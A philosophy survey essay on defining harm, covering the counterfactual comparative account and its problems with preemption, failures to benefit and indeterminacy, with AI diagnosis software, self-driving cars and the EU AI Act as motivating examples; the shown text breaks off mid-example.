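# Defining harm with causal models and actual causality

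## What a definition of harm has to settle

Harm is a central notion in moral philosophy, medicine and law, but philosophers disagree about when an event harms a person. Most accounts define harm either as making someone's life worse than it would otherwise have been or as causing them to be in a bad state, and every prominent account gives an implausible verdict on some fairly simple case. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that ethics would do better without the notion. Ten years later, two groups instead defined harm formally using causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. One group was Richens, Beard and Thompson, and the other was Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, whose work appears in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024).

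Events other than actions can harm people. Diseases and earthquakes do, and many would say omissions do too, as when a nurse forgets to give a patient insulin. Omissions are an awkward case because it is not obvious that something failing to happen counts as an event.

The English word "harm" adds a difficulty because it can refer to an event or to its result. A fall harms a climber, and the resulting broken leg is also called "a harm". Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, use the noun for the event, just as whatever surprises you is a surprise to you. Many philosophers who define harming through causation use the noun for the bad state that results. The choice of usage matters little, but the harmful event and the bad state can occur without each other. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, imagines a doctor who brings a patient from ten units below an acceptable level of health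 to five units below. The patient is still in a bad state, but the doctor has done no harm. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is not in a bad state, yet Rabenberg thinks the loss harms her a little. (Seana Shiffrin, who devised the example, thinks it does not.) To tell whether an event harmed someone, we therefore need to know how they came to be in their condition afterwards, as well as what that condition is.

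An event can also do harm in one respect and good on the whole. Surgery involves an incision, pain and a slow recovery, but may still leave the patient far better off. Philosophers call such an operation harmful *pro tanto*, that is, in some respect, but not harmful overall. In *Harm*, de Villiers-Botha (2018) suspects that this way of talking is confused, because one could equally say that the surgeon harms the patient but is justified by consent or by the greater harm averted. Both descriptions fit what happened to the patient, but they differ on whether "harm" refers to part of the effect or to the overall balance, so a definition has to specify which.

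### Wrongness, blame and theories of well-being

Harming someone is different from wronging them. Someone who kills an attacker in justified self-defence harms the attacker but does no wrong. A drunk driver who narrowly misses an unaware pedestrian has acted wrongly, though it is hard to find any harm. Joel Feinberg's definition of wronging, which *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* quotes, requires indefensible conduct that violates another person's right, regardless of how well the victim's life then goes.

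Harm is also separate from blame. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, repeats Bradley's point that a falling boulder harms the person it hits just as much as it would if someone had pushed it. The pusher's intentions affect how much blame they deserve, but not the injury. Both philosophers think people are more likely to call an act harmful when they already think it wrong. The evidence for and against a definition of harm consists largely of intuitive verdicts on invented cases, so verdicts on cases involving wrongdoing are probably weaker evidence than verdicts on cases like the falling boulder.

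Theories of well-being disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say that only pleasure and the absence of pain do, while others point to satisfied desires or to a list of goods such as friendship and health. "Well-being" here means how well a person's life goes for that person, by whichever of these theories is right. We learn from the theory of well-being that intense pain is bad in itself. A definition of harm takes that as given and specifies how losing a job or being under a bus must be connected to things like intense pain to count as harmful.

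### Why the definition matters in practice

In the translation of the Hippocratic Oath that Beckers and colleagues cite, physicians promise to do "no harm or injustice" to patients. They describe a hospital that uses software to look for tumours in brain scans. The software is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides accept that a human reader would probably have caught it. They can agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about what to compare the death with. The family compares it with what a human reader would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the software was the best available policy and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

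John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the best-known use of the notion of harm in political philosophy, allows the state to use force against people only "to prevent harm to others". Tahzib explains in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that critics of taxes on drugs and gambling, and of public funding for the arts, appeal to this principle. How much the principle protects depends on what harm is. Suppose a father gambles away money that he would otherwise have spent on his children's education. The state may step in if leaving them worse off than they would have been is enough for harm, but not if he has merely failed to benefit them.

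Beckers and colleagues use self-driving cars as their legal example. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland have recommended that the manufacturer, rather than the driver, be held responsible for a crash. Suppose that a car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a motorway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but that would give him ten seconds to respond, and the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. Bob says that the car harmed him, and that he would have found a way round if it had warned him. Whether he has a complaint against the manufacturer depends on whether his injury should be compared with what would have happened if the car had done nothing or if it had warned him.

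The European Union has legislated on harm from AI without defining the word. Beckers and colleagues point out that the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act contained more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", and that the European Commission had recorded a request from stakeholders to define the term. The Act adopted in 2024 has a list of 68 definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but harm is not among them. Some of the listed definitions still rely on it. "Risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a "serious incident" includes serious harm to a person's health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this July, narrows "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, so this term now also depends on the meaning of harm, through the definition of risk.

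The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices come somewhat closer to defining harm. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, "significant harm" in the guidelines covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. Sorting harms by kind would not help a court with Bob's case, because his injury is plainly physical and the dispute is over what to compare it with.

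### Bradley's tests and his scepticism

Bradley's 2012 paper *Doing Away with Harm* proposes seven tests for a definition of harm, which Rabenberg lists and discusses. A definition should fit the evident cases of harm and harmlessness; for example, it must not imply that killing someone is normally harmless. It should not presuppose any particular theory of well-being. It should allow for different sorts of beings, both as causes of harm and as victims. (Shiffrin's proposal, which ties harm to conflict with a person's will, does badly here if mice have no will, since mice can certainly be harmed.) It should not presuppose that harming is wrong. It should identify what all harms have in common rather than merely list them. Finally, harm as defined should be worth caring about when people deliberate about their own interests, and it should be the sort of thing that moral rules could sensibly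 restrict.

Rabenberg treats the tests as guidelines and has doubts about the two that concern importance. Read strictly, they would imply that anything too small to worry about is not a harm, but a minor harm is surely still a harm. And if the moral test requires more than some reason against harming, it is hard to reconcile with the rule against building wrongness into the definition.

De Villiers-Botha argues that the required neutrality between theories of well-being is an illusion, because people's views about what matters in a life already shape their judgments of whether any harm occurred. She seems right about the judgments, but a definition need not contain a theory of well-being. It can take one as an input and give different verdicts for different inputs. Two people who accept the same definition may then still disagree about a case because they hold different theories of well-being,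 and further work on the definition will not settle their disagreement.

Bradley concluded that no account of harm meets the criteria. He thought the counterexamples to the most widely discussed account were fatal, and no rival had won much support. He called the concept itself "a Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced by better-behaved ones. As Johansson and Risberg read him, people still have all the reasons they seemed to have to avoid hurting one another, but ethicists should stop using the concept of harm to state those reasons.

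Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing definitions does not show that the notion of harm is a jumble. Some of these definitions count too many events as harmful, and adding further ways for an event to qualify cannot fix that. They also argue that if moral disapproval distorts our judgments about harm, as Bradley holds, defenders of a definition can discount some of the judgments that conflict with it. They propose that an event harms a person if and only if it adversely affects their well-being. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) reviews the wider case for abandoning the concept, including the claims that it is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and finds it weak.

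These replies show that Bradley inferred too much from repeated failures, but they do less to meet the practical need. Whether the car's swerve "adversely affected" Bob's well-being is about as unclear as whether it harmed him. Johansson and Risberg accept that their definition leaves unclear cases unclear, and count this in its favour. That may be a merit in an analysis of an everyday concept, but a court or an engineer would want a definition that could, at least in principle, settle such cases.

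### Utility, counterfactuals and the main accounts

More exact definitions use two tools. The first is utility, a number that represents the person's well-being in a given outcome. For example, full recovery from an accident might have utility 1, a permanent limp 0.8 and death 0. The order of the numbers is enough to tell whether one outcome is worse than another. To tell how much worse, the distances between them must also be meaningful, and here the limp is much closer to recovery than to death. Economists often use utility to represent what a person prefers, but in this debate it represents how well the person's life goes. The definitions take the numbers as given.

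The other is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the bus had stopped in time, Robin would have walked home." The standard analysis, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis and adopted by Hanna, considers the "closest possible world" in which the bus stops in time, which is the complete course of events most like the actual one apart from that change. The counterfactual is true if Robin walks home in that world. But removing an event does not determine what replaces it. If the surgeon had not operated on Monday, she might have operated on Tuesday, a colleague might have stepped in, or the patient might have gone untreated. Alastair Norcross and others conclude that whether an act harms someone depends on the context in which we ask. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the more common view that some acts are harmful regardless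 of that context.

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. Temporal accounts compare the person's condition with their condition before the event. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) describes non-comparative accounts as equating harm with being badly off, whatever the alternative. On a causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes a state that is a harm for them, and versions differ over which states are harms. Baseline accounts ask whether the person is worse off than in some reference situation. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* uses the situation in which the agent does nothing to them.

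The two formal definitions borrow from several of these. Beckers and colleagues say, roughly, that an event harms a person when it causes their utility to be lower than a default utility fixed in advance. Richens, Beard and Thompson compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action.

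## Being worse off than one would have been

Applying the counterfactual comparative account takes two numbers: the person's well-being over their whole actual life, and their well-being over the life they lead in the closest possible world where the event does not happen. The harm is the difference between them:

harm of the event = lifetime well-being without the event − actual lifetime well-being

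A positive result means a harm of that size, a negative result means a benefit, and zero means the event made no difference to how well the person's life went. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* gives the example of a student who gets a vaccine. The injection hurts, but without it she would have fallen ill and her life would have gone worse, so the vaccine benefits her overall.

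Joel Feinberg used a version of this comparison in *Harm to Others* (1984), where the test for a setback to someone's interests is whether those interests are in a worse condition than they would otherwise have been in. Derek Parfit held in 1988 that the account captures the morally relevant sense of "harm". According to Thieme, it now has a broader range of supporters than any rival account.

The main attraction of the counterfactual account is its treatment of death. It is hard to name any bad state that a painless death causes for the person who dies. The account nevertheless counts the death as harmful if the person would otherwise have had good years, and as harmless if only misery lay ahead. It treats other losses in the same way. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, imagine that something stops a person from applying in time for a dream job that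 they would have got. The person is about as well off as before, but far worse off than they would have been. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, agrees that the account handles such cases better than causal accounts do, though he ultimately rejects it.

### The heart attack and the cannonball

In Bradley's counterexample, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, his body is hit by a flaming cannonball, which would have killed him if he had still been alive. Suppose his life up to this point is worth 60 and would have been worth 100 if he had lived to old age. We can ignore the pain and the extra millisecond.

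| What does not happen | Batman's lifetime well-being | Harm according to the account |
|---|---|---|
| The heart attack | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| The cannonball's impact | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Either of them | 100 | (not a single event) |

The heart attack makes no difference because the cannonball would have killed Batman anyway, and the cannonball makes no difference because he is already dead when it arrives. On this account, neither event harmed him, even though he has lost 40 units of well-being. Bradley thinks that the heart attack clearly harmed him, and that the cannonball is irrelevant to whether it did.

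This is a case of preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome and thereby stops a backup from doing so. Overdetermination, in which two or more events each suffice for the outcome and all of them operate, causes a similar problem. In Thieme's example, Al Capone shoots a rival gangster, Bugs Moran, while stepping on a TNT detonator. The bullet or the explosion alone would have killed Moran, so each act counts as neutral for him.

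Alastair Norcross devised an even harder case for the account. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach, gets angry with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has been practising anger management, and without it he would have dismembered Phil. The account therefore implies that the choking benefits Phil. Bradley objects that an attacker could then make his violence beneficial "merely by becoming a rage-filled lunatic" who would otherwise have done worse.

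Bradley is less firm about the heart attack. He grants that if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably would not care which of the two killed him, and should not. Defenders of the account can use this concession, but it does not apply to Phil, who has good reason to care whether Knight chokes him or leaves him alone.

### Defending the verdicts

In 2019, Johansson and Risberg examined the main responses to preemption and rejected all of them. Much of their argument depends on the difference between what Knight would have done and what he could have done. If he had not choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. But if we add that he could have left Phil alone, perhaps with slightly more effort, it is very hard to believe that the choking did Phil no harm.

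David Boonin does believe it. He compares Knight with a police officer who finds your car at an expired meter and, instead of writing a $25 ticket, takes four quarters from the car to feed the meter. If the officer was never going to walk away, taking the coins does not seem to harm you. Johansson and Risberg accept this if he could only take the coins or write the ticket. If he could have walked away, they think taking the coins does harm you, though he may have been entitled to do it. That verdict seems less secure than the one about Knight, since a driver might well thank the officer. Still, Boonin needs the same verdict in both cases, and the choking case is the clearer one.

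*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) relies on counterfactuals being sensitive to context. Suppose someone breaks your legs, and a killer would have murdered you if he had found you uninjured. We will say that the leg-breaker harmed you if we have in mind a world where everyone leaves you alone, but not if we have the killer in mind. This may explain why people disagree about some cases, but it does not help with Knight. We know from the story that he would otherwise have dismembered his victim, so the context already includes that alternative, and the choking still seems harmful.

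Klocksiem also distinguishes overall harm from harm in some respect, and Hanna develops this reply. He thinks that the account is right about Batman and that the heart attack harms Batman only in some respects. He begins with the view that an event harms someone in some respect if it is bad for them in itself, brings about something bad for them, or prevents something good. The heart attack meets these conditions because it is painful. It also seems bad because it kills Batman, but the conditions don't cover this, since the cannonball would have taken the same future from him. Hanna therefore adds that an event harms someone in some respect if it belongs to a group of events that together meet one of the conditions. Whether the heart attack harms Batman overall depends on whether it is more painful than the cannonball would have been.

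### Comparing types of act

Hanna does not extend this defence to Knight, at least if Knight acts freely. If choking Phil were the only way Knight could stop himself from doing worse, Hanna would accept that it benefits Phil. For free acts, Hanna thinks we should ask what would have happened if the agent had not freely performed any act of that type, rather than what would have happened without this particular act.

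Whether an act is harmful then depends on how we sort acts into types. Hanna sorts them by the agent's intentions, but Knight intends both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself. The choking is harmful if we classify it as an attempt to hurt Phil, because the alternative is then that Knight does not attack him. It is beneficial if we classify it as an act of restraint, because the alternative is then dismemberment. To avoid this contradiction, Hanna uses only the agent's fundamental intentions, meaning those we must cite to explain both what the agent did and what he would otherwise have done. Knight's intention to hurt Phil explains both the choking and the dismemberment, so the choking is classified as an attempt to hurt Phil and is therefore harmful.

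Johansson and Risberg reply with a case in which the Knight has two separate grudges. He chokes Phil so that nobody will speak in an annoying voice again. Without that aim, he would have torn Phil's arms off to stop him from writing more boring papers. The intentions now differ, so Hanna's principle implies that the choking benefits Phil, although his situation is the same as in the original story. In another of their cases, the Joker shoots Batman to gain control of Gotham City. If he had not fired, he would have tried to befriend Batman for the same purpose. If he had not wanted control, he would have shot Batman anyway to protect his reputation as a villain. The account that Hanna's principle replaces correctly counts the shooting as harmful, but the principle implies that it is harmless.

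Hanna could reply as he does to a similar objection, by suggesting that fundamental intentions can be complex. On this view, an agent who would either kick someone or steal from them has a single intention, to do one or the other. Likewise, the Joker intends to gain control of Gotham or protect his reputation, and without that intention he would not have shot anyone. This gives the right verdicts, but if we can join any two intentions with an "or" whenever a case requires it, we can no longer use the principle to predict much in advance.

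A simpler rule would count an act as harmful whenever the agent could have done something that left the person better off. This gives the right result for Knight, but as Johansson and Risberg point out, you could give a stranger everything you own at almost any moment. The rule implies that you harm that stranger, and everyone else you could have helped this way, by doing anything else.

### Events that harm together

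Neil Feit keeps the original account and adds what he calls plural harm. A group of events harms someone if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off if none of its events had occurred. The heart attack and the cannonball's impact together harm Batman, because he would have had another 40 units of well-being if neither had occurred. Likewise, Capone's shot and his explosion together harm Moran. The group must be the smallest to exclude irrelevant events; otherwise the heart attack, the cannonball and Fred Astaire's dancing in the distance would also together harm Batman.

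The principle compares what happened with what would have happened if *none* of the events had occurred, not with what would have happened if they had not *all* occurred. If Capone had not done both things, he would presumably have done one of them, and Moran would still have died. Feit's verdict therefore depends on a world more remote than the closest one in which the events do not all occur. He can stipulate this comparison, but it does not follow from the original idea alone that harm makes a difference for the worse.

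Knight's case is harder for Feit because the dismemberment never happens, so it cannot be one of the events that harm Phil. Feit points instead to Knight's rage, which did occur and which he thinks makes it true that Knight would have dismembered Phil. On his view, the rage and the choking together harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg object that this fails however we describe the rage. If Knight would not have attacked Phil at all without the rage, then the rage is a harmful group on its own, and the choking is as superfluous as Astaire's dancing. Suppose instead that other hostile feelings led Knight to attack, and the rage explains only why he would have dismembered Phil. Without the rage and the choking, Knight would still have had those other feelings and would probably have hurt Phil just as badly in some other way. If we add those feelings to the group, the choking is superfluous again.

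They also doubt that Feit's principle captures what people mean when they say that events harmed someone together. If Batman dies of two tiny heart attacks, each of which would have done nothing without the other, it is natural to say that the heart attacks harmed him together. But he would have survived if either had not happened, so each counts as harmful alone, and the pair is not the smallest group.

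Magnus Jedenheim-Edling is more sympathetic. He thinks Feit's account does better than it first appears to but still fails on Norcross's cases, and he has proposed a different principle of plural harm to cover them. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg give general reasons to doubt that any appeal to plural harm will solve either preemption or overdetermination.

Because of these failures, Johansson and Risberg suspect that whichever world we choose for the comparison, there will be cases where the person's well-being in that world is irrelevant to whether the event harmed them. They present this as a reason to look at other theories and do not claim to have proved it. Two later proposals test this suspicion.

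### Worse than nothing

When Knight tells Phil that the alternative was dismemberment, Phil can reply that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him alone. Immerman builds his account on this reply in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. On his account, you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Knight therefore harms Phil, and Capone's shot harms Moran, who would have lived if Capone had done nothing to him. The account also avoids counting some harmless acts as harms. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed even more. On the original account your kind words harm her. On Immerman's they don't, because they leave her better off than if you had done nothing.

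The proposal is less helpful when the backup comes from somewhere else. Immerman imagines that two rival gangs have each ordered a member to kill the same politician. If one gangster does nothing, the other will kill the politician, so the killer does not leave his victim worse off than if he had done nothing. Immerman is inclined to accept this, since he thinks you do not harm a pedestrian if you push her out of the path of one car and another car unexpectedly kills her. He adds that we can test whether a set of actions was harmful by supposing that none of the agents had done anything. Batman's case has the same structure. Immerman suggests extending his account to events by asking what would have happened if the event had done nothing to the person, but if the heart attack had done nothing to Batman, the cannonball would have killed him.

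*The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) identifies a more basic problem that arises when someone does two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him even without singing. If the kick lowers Brian's well-being by 10 units and the song raises it by 4, Brian ends up 6 units worse off than if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the worse-than-nothing account counts the singing as harmful. In the reverse case, Alexandra's kick lowers Brianna's well-being by 4 units and her song raises it by 10. Brianna ends up 6 units better off than if Alexandra had done nothing, so the kick counts as harmless. The original account gets both cases right because its comparison removes only the act being assessed.

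Judging everything Alexander did to Brian as a whole gives a sensible answer, but leaves open which of his acts was harmful. Another revision compares a world where the agent performs only the act in question with one where the agent does nothing. This gives the right answer for the kicks and songs. But Johansson and Risberg describe someone who injects a person with two chemicals that together cause enormous pleasure, although either alone would cause enormous pain. On the revised account, each injection is harmful, even though the person felt only pleasure.

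### Choosing the relevant options

Thieme thinks the comparison is sound but that it is a mistake to apply it to every act in the same way. His main example is a patient, Arya, who must take exactly one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her and give her a flourishing life. One blue drug would relieve some of her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living. The other blue drug would do nothing and leave her even worse off. Arya does not know what the drugs do, and she takes the one that relieves some symptoms because she likes blue. If she had not taken it, she would have taken the useless one.

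The original account implies that Arya's choice to take the drug benefits her. Thieme adapts an argument by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg to show why this is a problem. You seem to lack sufficient self-interested reason to choose a life not worth living when a good life is available. You also seem to have sufficient self-interested reason to perform any act that benefits you overall. Together with the original account, these two principles imply that Arya both has and lacks sufficient self-interested reason to take the drug.

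Describing Arya's options differently changes the result. Taking *a blue drug* harms her, because otherwise she would have taken the red one. Similarly, Capone's *shooting* Moran makes no difference to Moran, but Capone's *killing* him does. Thieme concludes that the only sets of options relevant to assessing harm are those whose members bear directly on the questions about a person's interests that the situation raises.

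Fred Feldman made a related suggestion in 1991. When a soldier's early death preempts a slightly later one, he thought, the tragedy is that the soldier died so young, rather than that he died at that exact moment. But Feldman applied the original account to every description alike, and Immerman objects that this makes Knight's *choking* Phil harmless even if his *attacking* Phil is harmful. Thieme can set that verdict aside because he declares some descriptions irrelevant. Whether his proposal succeeds then depends on whether we can identify the question that a situation raises without first deciding what was harmful. He also formulates it for acts, and leaves extending it to events for later work. Nobody chooses anything in the story of Batman's heart attack, so it is not obvious what question that situation raises.

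### If physics is chancy

Pitcovski and Peet raise a problem that does not involve backup causes. On the standard analysis, "if I had let go of this ball, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in all the closest worlds where I let go. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that the ball would stay in the air. A world where this happens can have the same past and laws as ours, so it is as close as the worlds where the ball falls. The sentence is therefore not true.

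They apply this to someone who dies at 20. Suppose there are four equally close worlds in which she lives on. In three of them, her remaining years add 2, 4 and 6 units to the value of her life. In the fourth, a freak quantum event damages the pain centre of her brain, and her remaining years subtract 10. The value of her death then lies somewhere between a harm of 6 and a benefit of 10, and nothing determines where. Almost any event has some freakish alternatives, so almost no event is definitely harmful.

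Pitcovski and Peet accept some indeterminacy about harm. If a driver dies just before a coin toss that would have led her either to treasure or to kidnappers, they accept that there is no fact about whether her death harmed her. They object that, under this definition, the same would be true of nearly everything, including torture. A defender might hope that physics is deterministic, but they reply that genocide would harm its victims even in an indeterministic world, and a definition of harm should allow for this.

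One can keep the freakish worlds from mattering by holding that a single world is closest as a matter of brute fact, by counting only what happens in most of the closest worlds, or by treating freakish worlds as more distant. Pitcovski and Peet argue that all three approaches fail when a freak event actually happens. In their example, a person's life is heading for a total value of −100 until a process begins that would raise it to +150. An event E stops the process, but then a freak quantum event, which could not have happened without E, raises the total to +200.

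- E benefits the person by 200 − 150 = 50, because without E the process would have continued.
- Now suppose that E had not happened, so that the total was 150. From there, the closest worlds in which E does happen are ordinary ones, with no freak event, and the total in them is −100. The absence of E would therefore have benefited the person by 150 − (−100) = 250.

So the absence of E would have benefited the person five times as much as E did, even though they are better off with E. Someone who always chose the option that would benefit them more could end up with the worse one. The freak event could be as ordinary as a lottery draw. In December 2020, South Africa's national lottery drew the numbers 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and 20 people held winning tickets. If remarkable events make a world distant, the same reversal can occur for someone whose life was greatly improved by that draw.

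Pitcovski and Peet would prefer to give up the counterfactual account, though they admit that no existing rival deals as well with death. If we ignore the freakish worlds, the account still gives sensible results for most harms that have actually happened. The reversals appear when we compare an actual benefit with one that a person would have received in other circumstances, so the argument seems more damaging to using the account to guide decisions than to using it to assess past events.

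### An objection from ordinary cases

Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, thinks that objections from special cases have limited force, and argues that counterfactual accounts get most *standard* cases of harm wrong. On such accounts, an event harms a person only if it is true that they would have been better off had the event, or some state of affairs it caused, not occurred. Wingårdh holds that in most standard cases it is neither true that the person would have been better off nor true that they would not have been. If he is right, most ordinary harms do not meet these accounts' condition for harm.

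Suppose a woman breaks her wrist in a mugging. If the mugging had not happened, she might have walked home safely, or the mugger might have attacked her more violently at the next corner. If the closest worlds include both kinds, she is better off in some of them but not all, so neither claim is true on the standard analysis. Asking about the broken wrist instead of the mugging does not help, because there are also many ways she might not have broken it. In the Batman case, by contrast, there is a definite answer about what would have happened, but it leads to the wrong verdict.

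A defender could count what happens in most of the closest worlds, but would then face the reversals that Pitcovski and Peet describe. Or the defender could insist that in the closest worlds the mugger walks past, and that the victim is better off in all of them. That is plausible for the evening of the mugging, but the account compares whole lives. Without the mugging, she would have got home at a different time, met different people and perhaps taken a different job, and in at least some of those worlds her life would probably have gone worse for reasons unrelated to the mugger.

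## The difference between harming and failing to benefit

The counterfactual comparative account implies that there is no harm in the case of Batman's heart attack, although there seems to be some, and it can also imply that there is harm when there seems to be none. In another of Bradley's examples, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would be happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. Suppose Robin's life is worth 100 without the clubs and would have been worth 101 with them. If Batman would otherwise have given Robin the clubs, the account implies that his change of mind harms Robin by 101 − 100 = 1. Bradley objects that Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin, which is not a way of harming him.

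The account treats withholding a larger gift as a greater harm, so if Batman had been about to give Robin a fortune, changing his mind would count as an enormous harm. Most people also think harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit them. The account makes this hard to explain because it treats Batman's change of mind as just as harmful as stealing the clubs from Robin's porch.

However, it does not count every failure to benefit as a harm. Hanna imagines that Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. In the closest world where he does not make that decision, he may stay undecided or never think of the idea, and either way Robin still has no Batmobile. The golf clubs are different because Batman already intended to give them away.

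### Leaving out omissions

Some omissions seem to harm people. Suppose a woman promises to water her neighbour's plants while he is away, then forgets, and the plants die. Or suppose a doctor forgets to treat a patient's infection and the patient loses a leg. These cases are a problem for the reply that not giving someone a present does not harm them because only events can harm people and not giving a present is not an event. Hanna uses this reply for cases where the agent simply does nothing. If omissions cannot harm anyone, neither the woman nor the doctor did any harm. Pointing to something they did instead does not help. If the woman had not been watching television, she might have read a book, and the plants would still have died.

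De Villiers-Botha adds that the reply makes harm depend on whether the agent thinks of helping. If Batman comes across Robin drowning and it never occurs to him to help, there is no event on Batman's side to assess. If he thinks about helping and decides against it, his decision is an event that may count as harmful. De Villiers-Botha objects that this excuses people who have no regard for others. That objection is partly about blame, which is separate from harm. But Robin dies in both cases, and it is odd that only the second might include a harmful event on Batman's part.

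Failing to benefit someone can also involve a positive act. In a version of the golf clubs case in *Harming as making worse off* (Purves, 2019), Batman takes a few swings with the clubs and decides to keep them because they feel so good. Swinging a club is clearly an event, and without it Robin would have got his present. The philosopher Fiona Woollard gives a more familiar example in *On doing and allowing harm* (3:16 AM). Someone who cancels a direct debit to a charity does something, but on her view merely allows the resulting harm.

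Counting omissions as events makes matters worse, because almost everyone would then be suffering harm almost all the time. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, discuss Clark, who has a $50 bill in his pocket and does not give it to Jimmy. If Jimmy's not receiving $50 is an event, it harms him, because he would have received the money had that event not occurred. Even if Clark had given him the $50, Jimmy's not receiving $1,000 would have been another event that harmed him.

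### Accepting the verdict

Hanna thinks Batman does harm Robin, though only a little. He argues that the Joker's persuasion harms Robin because it stops Robin from getting a benefit. It does this only by changing Batman's mind, so if the change of mind is harmless, the persuasion must be harmless too. To show that preventing a benefit can be harmful, he gives the example of a thief who steals medicine you are bringing to someone, and who surely harms her because she needs it to survive.

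Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they disapprove of the Joker's conduct but not of Batman's. He also separates the size of a harm from its moral importance. Keeping a fortune you had planned to give away may do a large harm even if you have no strong reason to stick to the plan. Anyone who still thinks golf clubs are too trivial can set a minimum size for harm, though withholding a large enough gift will always exceed it.

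The step from the medicine to the golf clubs seems to me the weak point if it is stated as a general rule. Someone can think that the thief harms the patient because she needs the medicine, and still doubt that the Joker harms Robin.

Feit (2019), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, also accepts that Batman harms Robin. He classifies such cases as preventive harm and argues that this fits a variety of plausible views about the moral significance of harm. Folland (2023), in *Feit on the normative importance of harm*, replies that Feit's defence gives harm too small a role in moral theory. Accepting the verdict on Batman also does not explain the case of the forgetful doctor. If the doctor had considered treatment and decided against it, his decision would count as harmful. But forgetting counts as harmful only if omissions are events, and in that case the failure to give Jimmy $1,000 does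 too.

*Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (Klocksiem, 2022) accepts that Robin suffers a harm but denies that Batman does it. On Klocksiem's view, someone does harm only if they are causally or morally responsible for a "final" harm, one that is not harmful merely because of what it produces. Stubbing a toe is harmful because it produces pain, and the pain is the final harm. An agent is causally responsible for a final harm if they contribute enough to the causal chain leading to it, and morally responsible if they breach an obligation by causing it or failing to prevent it. Klocksiem thinks Batman does no harm because his role is passive and he has no obligation to give the clubs away. The doctor and the woman who promised to water the plants have obligations, so they do harm.

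These verdicts on the agents are right, but Carlson, Johansson and Risberg point out that critics also find it implausible that Batman's *decision* harms Robin, a claim Klocksiem still accepts. They add that just as someone who performs a kick thereby kicks, someone who does a thing that is a harm to you thereby does you harm. This argument depends heavily on English usage. Their other objection is more serious. Robin feels no pain, and nothing else that happens to him seems to be a final harm. The best candidate is something like his *not* being happier, but if that is an event, everyone suffers harm whenever they could have been happier.

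### Making and allowing

Purves keeps the comparison and adds a condition. An event harms someone only if they would have been better off without it and it *makes* them have their level of well-being, rather than merely allowing them to have it. When you bowl, your throw makes the pins fall, while your partner's decision not to trip you merely allows them to fall. Following Woollard, Purves holds that an event makes something happen if it leads to it through an unbroken chain of suitable facts. Facts about what is the case are suitable, while facts about what is not the case usually break the chain.

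Ownership can also matter. If the Joker takes the clubs from Robin's porch, he makes Robin worse off, but if Batman carries them from his own doorstep back to his garage, he merely fails to benefit Robin. The movements are much the same, and Purves knows of no theory of causation that distinguishes the two cases. If he is right, replacing the comparison with a causal claim will not by itself separate harming from failing to benefit.

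Under Purves's condition, Batman does no harm, whether he changes his mind or swings the clubs, but neither, it seems, does the woman who forgot the plants. They died because she did *not* water them, which is a fact about what was not the case. The same goes for the doctor. Purves leaves out a further condition in Woollard's original theory, about claims people have on grounds other than need. A promise may create such a claim, so restoring the condition might let the theory count the woman as doing harm, but whether she did would then depend on what she owed her neighbour.

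The condition also still counts too much as harm. In Johansson and Risberg's objection to Purves, Batman has two sets of clubs, one excellent and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the excellent one. The gift causes Robin to be as well off as he is, and Robin would have been even better off without it, so it meets both of Purves's conditions for harm. If Batman had kept both sets, he would merely have failed to benefit Robin. Carlson and colleagues show that Klocksiem's principles have the same result. It is hard to believe that a generous present harms Robin when giving him nothing would not.

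### Harm as a guide to choice

*More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) argues that the counterfactual account not only gives wrong verdicts but also conflicts with a modest principle about self-interest. According to this principle, you have some self-interested reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to choose an option that would benefit you over one that would not, and an option that would not harm you over one that would.

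Suppose you can throw a dart at either of two boards. You win $1,000 for hitting board 1, $1,200 for hitting a thin ring around it, and $100 for hitting board 2. You are good enough to hit either board, but not to hit the ring on purpose. If you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring by accident, and if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything.

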